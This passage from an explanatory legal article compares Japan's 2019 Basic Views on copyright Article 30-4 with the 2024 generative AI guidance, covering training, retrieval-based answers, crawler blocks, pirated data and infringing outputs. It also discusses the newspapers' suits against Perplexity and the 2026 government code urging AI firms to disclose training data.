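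The dictionary and film examples come from question 31, where the Agency says only that such displays may be excluded, depending on how the service uses the work. They show that using a small percentage of a work does not guarantee that the exemption applies, because an excerpt that is minor by every outward measure can still replace the original for many users.

The author list in question 37 does not qualify, whatever the length of its extracts, because it only displays information that someone has already put together. A web directory that people compile by hand can qualify under question 35, because the service still searches for addresses and returns them. The list's maker would need permission for the extracts or another limitation that covers them, such as the one for quotation.

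## How later guidance applied the 2019 reading to generative AI

The Basic Views contain no example of a model that writes or draws on request. Such software existed when the government was preparing the 2018 amendment, but it was not yet widely used. Once it was, creators, developers and users wanted to know how Article 30-4 applied to it.

The Legal Subcommittee of the Council's copyright subdivision took up the question in July 2023. It held seven meetings, heard from all three groups and adopted the 2024 AI guidance on 15 March 2024. Its thirteen members, including Ueno, were scholars, practising lawyers and a Tokyo District Court judge. The Agency held a seminar on the subject in 2023 and followed the guidance with a checklist in July 2024.

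Like the Basic Views, the guidance does not bind courts. The subcommittee notes that copyright concerns rights between private parties, so officials do not set the standard as they would for a regulation. It published its views because courts had made few rulings on generative AI and people wanted answers sooner. It declined to assess any particular product.

### Kept, extended or changed

The subcommittee cites the Basic Views for the 2018 amendment's aim of freeing uses that barely affect the market for works, the economic argument behind the enjoyment test, and the example of a database sold for analysis. It also repeats the 2019 definition of enjoyment and the rule on mixed purposes almost word for word.

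| Question | Basic Views (2019) | 2024 AI guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Non-enjoyment use | Same, however much data it takes | Kept |
| Training meant to reproduce the training works | General rule on mixed purposes, not applied to AI | Concurrent enjoyment purpose, so no exemption | Extended |
| Imitating a style | Not discussed | Allowed, unless creative expression is copied too | New |
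| Answering from retrieved documents | Search and analysis services only | Article 30-4 or 47-5, depending on what the answer is meant to show | Extended |
| Blocked crawlers | No effect under Article 30-4 by themselves | Can help show that a database will be sold, which may trigger the proviso | Extended |
| Known pirated copies | No specific rule under Article 30-4 | Developers should avoid them, and using them raises the risk of liability for outputs | New |
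| Infringing outputs | Not discussed | Ordinary infringement test | New |

None of these answers openly contradicts the Basic Views, but anyone who thinks, like Matsushita, that information analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose would call the answer in the second row a change.

### Training that aims to reproduce works

The subcommittee keeps the 2019 answer for ordinary training. The Basic Views left vague whether a developer exceeds what is necessary merely by copying a great many works. The subcommittee concludes that the developer does not, since deep learning needs a great deal of data.

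The exemption does not apply if the developer copies works so that the model will output all or part of their creative expression. The subcommittee's example is deliberate overfitting, which means training a model so closely on certain works that it reproduces them. This is most likely in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, often on a small set of works. Without a deliberate plan to reproduce the works, the exemption depends on whether the developer still aimed to produce outputs in which people could directly perceive the works' expression.

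The enjoyment that counts against the exemption is enjoyment of the training works themselves, so a developer does not lose it merely by expecting to enjoy the pictures the model generates.

The exemption depends on the developer's purpose when copying the works, but later events can be evidence of that purpose. A few outputs that resemble training works do not normally prove an enjoyment purpose. Extremely frequent resemblances may help to prove one, unless users caused them by asking for copies. Some members thought that effective measures against infringing outputs would suggest that the developer had no enjoyment purpose. This reasoning largely answers the question left open by the 2019 example of photographs turned into 3D graphics. If the maker plans from the start to reproduce the photographs' expression, the copies made along the way are not exempt either.

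Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so the subcommittee accepts that a model may imitate an artist's style. However, a small set of works by one artist may share creative expression as well as a style, and training a model in order to reproduce that shared expression is not exempt. The subcommittee leaves the boundary between the two to case-by-case judgment, which is of limited help to an illustrator whose style and expression are hard to separate.

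### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a model, which writes the answer. The operator usually has to copy the documents first and convert them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that make the documents searchable by meaning.

The subcommittee applies Article 30-4 to this copying if the operator does not aim to output the documents' creative expression. If the operator does have that aim, Article 47-5 may still permit the preparatory database and short excerpts in the answers, subject to its usual conditions. Those conditions exclude an image generator that blends an existing picture into a new one, because the borrowed part cannot be separated from the result.

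### Blocked crawlers and databases for sale

The subcommittee's boldest step is to extend the proviso's 2019 example, a database sold for analysis, to data supplied online, for instance through an API (an interface that lets programs fetch data). Suppose a publisher puts articles on its website for people to read and also sells API access to a database arranged for analysis. The subcommittee thinks a developer who avoids paying by copying a substantial collection from the website may fall under the proviso.

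It then extends the argument to databases that do not exist yet. An owner's objection to training is not enough by itself, since a limitation exists to allow use without consent. But the proviso may apply if:

- the site uses robots.txt or a password to keep AI crawlers out
- the block, together with past datasets or licensing deals, suggests that the owner will sell an analysis database containing the site's data
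- the developer gets round the block and collects large amounts of that data

Blocking several of the main AI crawlers counts as evidence, even if the site does not block them all, because robots.txt had no way to exclude AI crawlers as a class while admitting other crawlers. The subcommittee mentions the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, which block such crawlers and sell licences for data mining.

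Some members doubted that getting round a block necessarily harms a future market. Others argued that the harm would be to the database, not to each article in it, so the author of a single article could not rely on the proviso. Another view was that, for uses already legal before 2019, the proviso should exclude only databases made for analysts, since the Diet had wanted those uses to remain exempt.

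A publisher therefore still has much to prove, including that its database is creative enough to be protected as a work. The subcommittee also leaves open whether the proviso covers cases other than databases.

### Pirated training data

The subcommittee accepts that developers often cannot tell whether a copy on the internet is pirated. The Agency had reasoned similarly in 2019 about unpublished works. Unauthorised copies also range from whole comics on piracy sites to social media posts that fall slightly outside the rules on quotation.

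The guidance nevertheless says firmly that developers should not collect data from a site they know to carry pirated copies, but it does not conclude that doing so makes the training itself unlawful. The main legal consequence is that a developer who knowingly used such a site is more likely to be held responsible if the model's outputs infringe. Some members would also have counted knowledge of piracy in favour of applying the proviso.

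### When outputs infringe

For outputs, the subcommittee uses the same test as for people who work without AI. An output infringes if it is similar to an existing work and relies on it. It is similar if people can perceive the earlier work's essential expressive features in it. Reliance is harder to judge, because a user may never have seen the work that the model imitates:

- There is reliance if the user knew the work, for instance if they uploaded it or named it in a prompt.
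- If the user did not know the work but the developer trained the model on it, a court would normally presume reliance. The user may rebut this by showing that filters or the system's design keep the expression of training works out of its outputs.
- If neither is true, the resemblance is a coincidence and the output does not infringe.

A court can stop an infringing use even if the user was not at fault, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal penalties require intent. An innocent user may still have to pay the copyright owner a reasonable fee.

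When AI output infringes copyright, the user is normally the infringer. The developer or service provider is more likely to be liable if the system often produces infringing copies, or if the company knows the system is likely to produce them and does nothing to prevent it. Preventive measures make the company less likely to be liable, even if a user deliberately tries to produce a copy.

Copyright owners cannot usually have a trained model destroyed, because the model is not normally a copy of the works it was trained on and can produce outputs unlike them. The subcommittee makes an exception for a model that is very likely to produce outputs similar to those works, since their expression may be said to remain in it. An owner has a better chance of getting a work removed from a dataset if the developer is likely to infringe by using it again.

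### Three cases under both documents

Under the Basic Views, a company may lawfully collect public web pages to pretrain a general language model, unless it copies something like a database sold for analysis. The 2024 guidance leads to the same result, but the company has more to check. It should look for crawler blocks on sites that sell data or seem likely to, exclude known piracy sites, and reduce the risk of outputs that copy the training works. It does not need to exclude the works of every author who objects.

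Someone fine-tunes an image model on forty pictures by one illustrator and offers the model to the public. Question 11 of the Basic Views, read alone, suggests this is lawful, but the rule on mixed purposes suggests it is not if the aim is to reproduce the pictures. Under the 2024 guidance, the training is exempt if the aim is only to imitate the illustrator's general style, but not if it is to reproduce a distinctive drawing that recurs across the pictures. A hobbyist who trains a model at home can rely on the separate exception for private copying, whatever the aim, but that exception does not allow passing the dataset to others.

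One example is a company that copies news articles into a database and answers readers' questions from them. Under the 2019 document, Article 47-5 would permit short excerpts alongside search results, but the document does not discuss answers that replace a list of results. Under the 2024 guidance, an answer that reports only the facts in an article does not use the article's expression, so Article 30-4 can cover copying the article into the database. If the company means to repeat the journalist's wording, it has to rely on Article 47-5 and keep the borrowed passages minor and incidental. It needs permission to reproduce most of an article, even if it links to the source.

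### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

This last case resembles the suits three newspapers brought against the American company Perplexity in 2025. Ota and Sasaki (2025), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, explain in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* that Perplexity's service collects information from the web and shows users a summarised answer instead of the list of links a traditional search engine gives.

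Yomiuri is seeking an injunction and about 2.1 billion yen from Perplexity, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). Nikkei and Asahi sued the company jointly in the Tokyo District Court on 26 August 2025, seeking an injunction and 2.2 billion yen each. MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025) reports that they accuse Perplexity of copying and storing their articles since at least June 2024. They also allege that it ignored robots.txt and attributed inaccurate summaries to them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity was disputing the claims in both suits in May 2026; the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) records this for the Nikkei and Asahi suit.

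If Perplexity relies on the flexible limitations, the court will probably have to decide how much of the articles' expression appears in the answers and whether that use is minor. The robots.txt allegation could help the newspapers argue that the proviso to Article 30-4 applies. It could also matter under Article 47-5, which requires services that return web addresses to respect such instructions when showing results.

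If the defendant is foreign, a court must also decide which country's law applies. The subcommittee treats it as a sign that Japanese law applies if the crawler runs on a server in Japan, or if the service sends users in Japan outputs that contain existing works. A newspaper may therefore have an easier case under Japanese law over answers shown to readers in Japan than over copies made on servers abroad.

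An Osaka company's suit concerns whether an image made with AI has copyright at all. Kansai Television's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI* (2026) reports that the company, Sai, is suing a hair salon in Chiba for 26 million yen, accusing it of using AI to rework Sai's AI-made images of hair models. The salon replies that the resemblance is accidental and that such images have no copyright. Neither side is certain to win under the 2024 guidance, because it takes into account how far a person's detailed instructions and revisions shaped the expression.

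### What creators and developers objected to

The 2024 guidance lists complaints that the subcommittee gathered before giving its own view. Creators objected to training without permission, to the use of pirated copies, and to models that could produce infringing works in large numbers. They also feared that imitations of their style or voice would take work away from them, and that a flood of AI output would leave less room for new creations.

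The subcommittee's main answer on the loss of work is that lower demand for an artist is not a harm copyright prevents, unless the outputs copy the artist's expression. Quite a few members disagreed, thinking that replacing demand for particular creators could count as unreasonable harm under the proviso. The subcommittee also says imitation might sometimes be unlawful under general civil law, for instance if it wrongfully injures someone's business.

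On payment, the paper similarly says that a compulsory compensation scheme within copyright law would be hard to justify given the economic argument behind Article 30-4. It suggests considering market-based ways to return more money to creators instead. Creators, however, object to the economic argument itself. An illustrator can lose commissions to a model trained on their pictures, even if nobody viewed the pictures during training.

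Developers, by contrast, worried that they might infringe by accident or be held liable for users who set out to make copies. The subcommittee responded with factors for deciding liability, which count in favor of companies that prevent infringing outputs. It also asked developers to publish the names of their crawlers, and asked copyright owners to say which databases they sell or plan to sell. Without that information, a developer may have no practical way to know when the proviso applies.

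Ryo Shimanami, a Kobe University law professor who sat on the subcommittee, still described the conflict as unresolved in September 2026. He told Kansai Television that a legal system under which creators could no longer make a living must be wrong somewhere, but that excessively strong rights could kill a useful technology.

### The government's 2026 code

On 25 August 2026, the government adopted a Principles-Code on generative AI and intellectual property, inspired by the AI promotion act of 2025, that urges AI firms to disclose their training data. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* notes that the code is not legally binding. It therefore cannot alter Article 30-4, though it may help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their works.

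The code covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, including foreign ones. They can choose whether to accept it, and those that do must either follow each principle or explain why not. Akinai (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*, sets out its three principles:

- Publish an outline of the models, training data and crawlers, and say what the company does about paywalls, robots.txt and piracy sites.
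- Tell owners who are suing or preparing to sue whether the training data include material from a given web address.
- Answer the same question for users who notice that an output resembles someone else's work.

The last two bear directly on infringement, because proof that a developer trained on a work normally supports a presumption of reliance. Under the 2024 guidance, a party without that proof would have to ask a court to order the developer to produce its data, or argue reliance from a very close resemblance.

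Five companies filed on the first day, 26 October 2026. Akinai reports that SB Intuitions agreed to answer enquiries within reasonable limits, while Google and ABEJA declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. Google said that a model does not store its sources' addresses, that the company cannot reliably confirm whether it used a particular one, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. ABEJA said it did not hold the addresses. The government does not review these explanations, so a copyright owner who is refused an answer still has to go to court.

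The Japan Association of New Economy asked in January 2026 which article of the AI act the code was based on, and what would count as an adequate explanation for not following a principle. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the later assurance that companies would not be forced to disclose sensitive information. The Communist Party newspaper *Akahata* (2026) objected in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* that the code had no penalties and neglected owners' rights.

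Copyright policy has moved more slowly. The Council's policy subcommittee began a new term on 27 August 2026 with its programme for the term and hearings on piracy, according to the Agency's *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第1回）を開催します* (2026). The Agency's notice for the 9 November meeting again names only one subject, piracy. The Agency was also preparing to implement a 2026 amendment to the Copyright Act, but its recruitment notice for that work concerns a right over the public playing of records and does not mention AI training.
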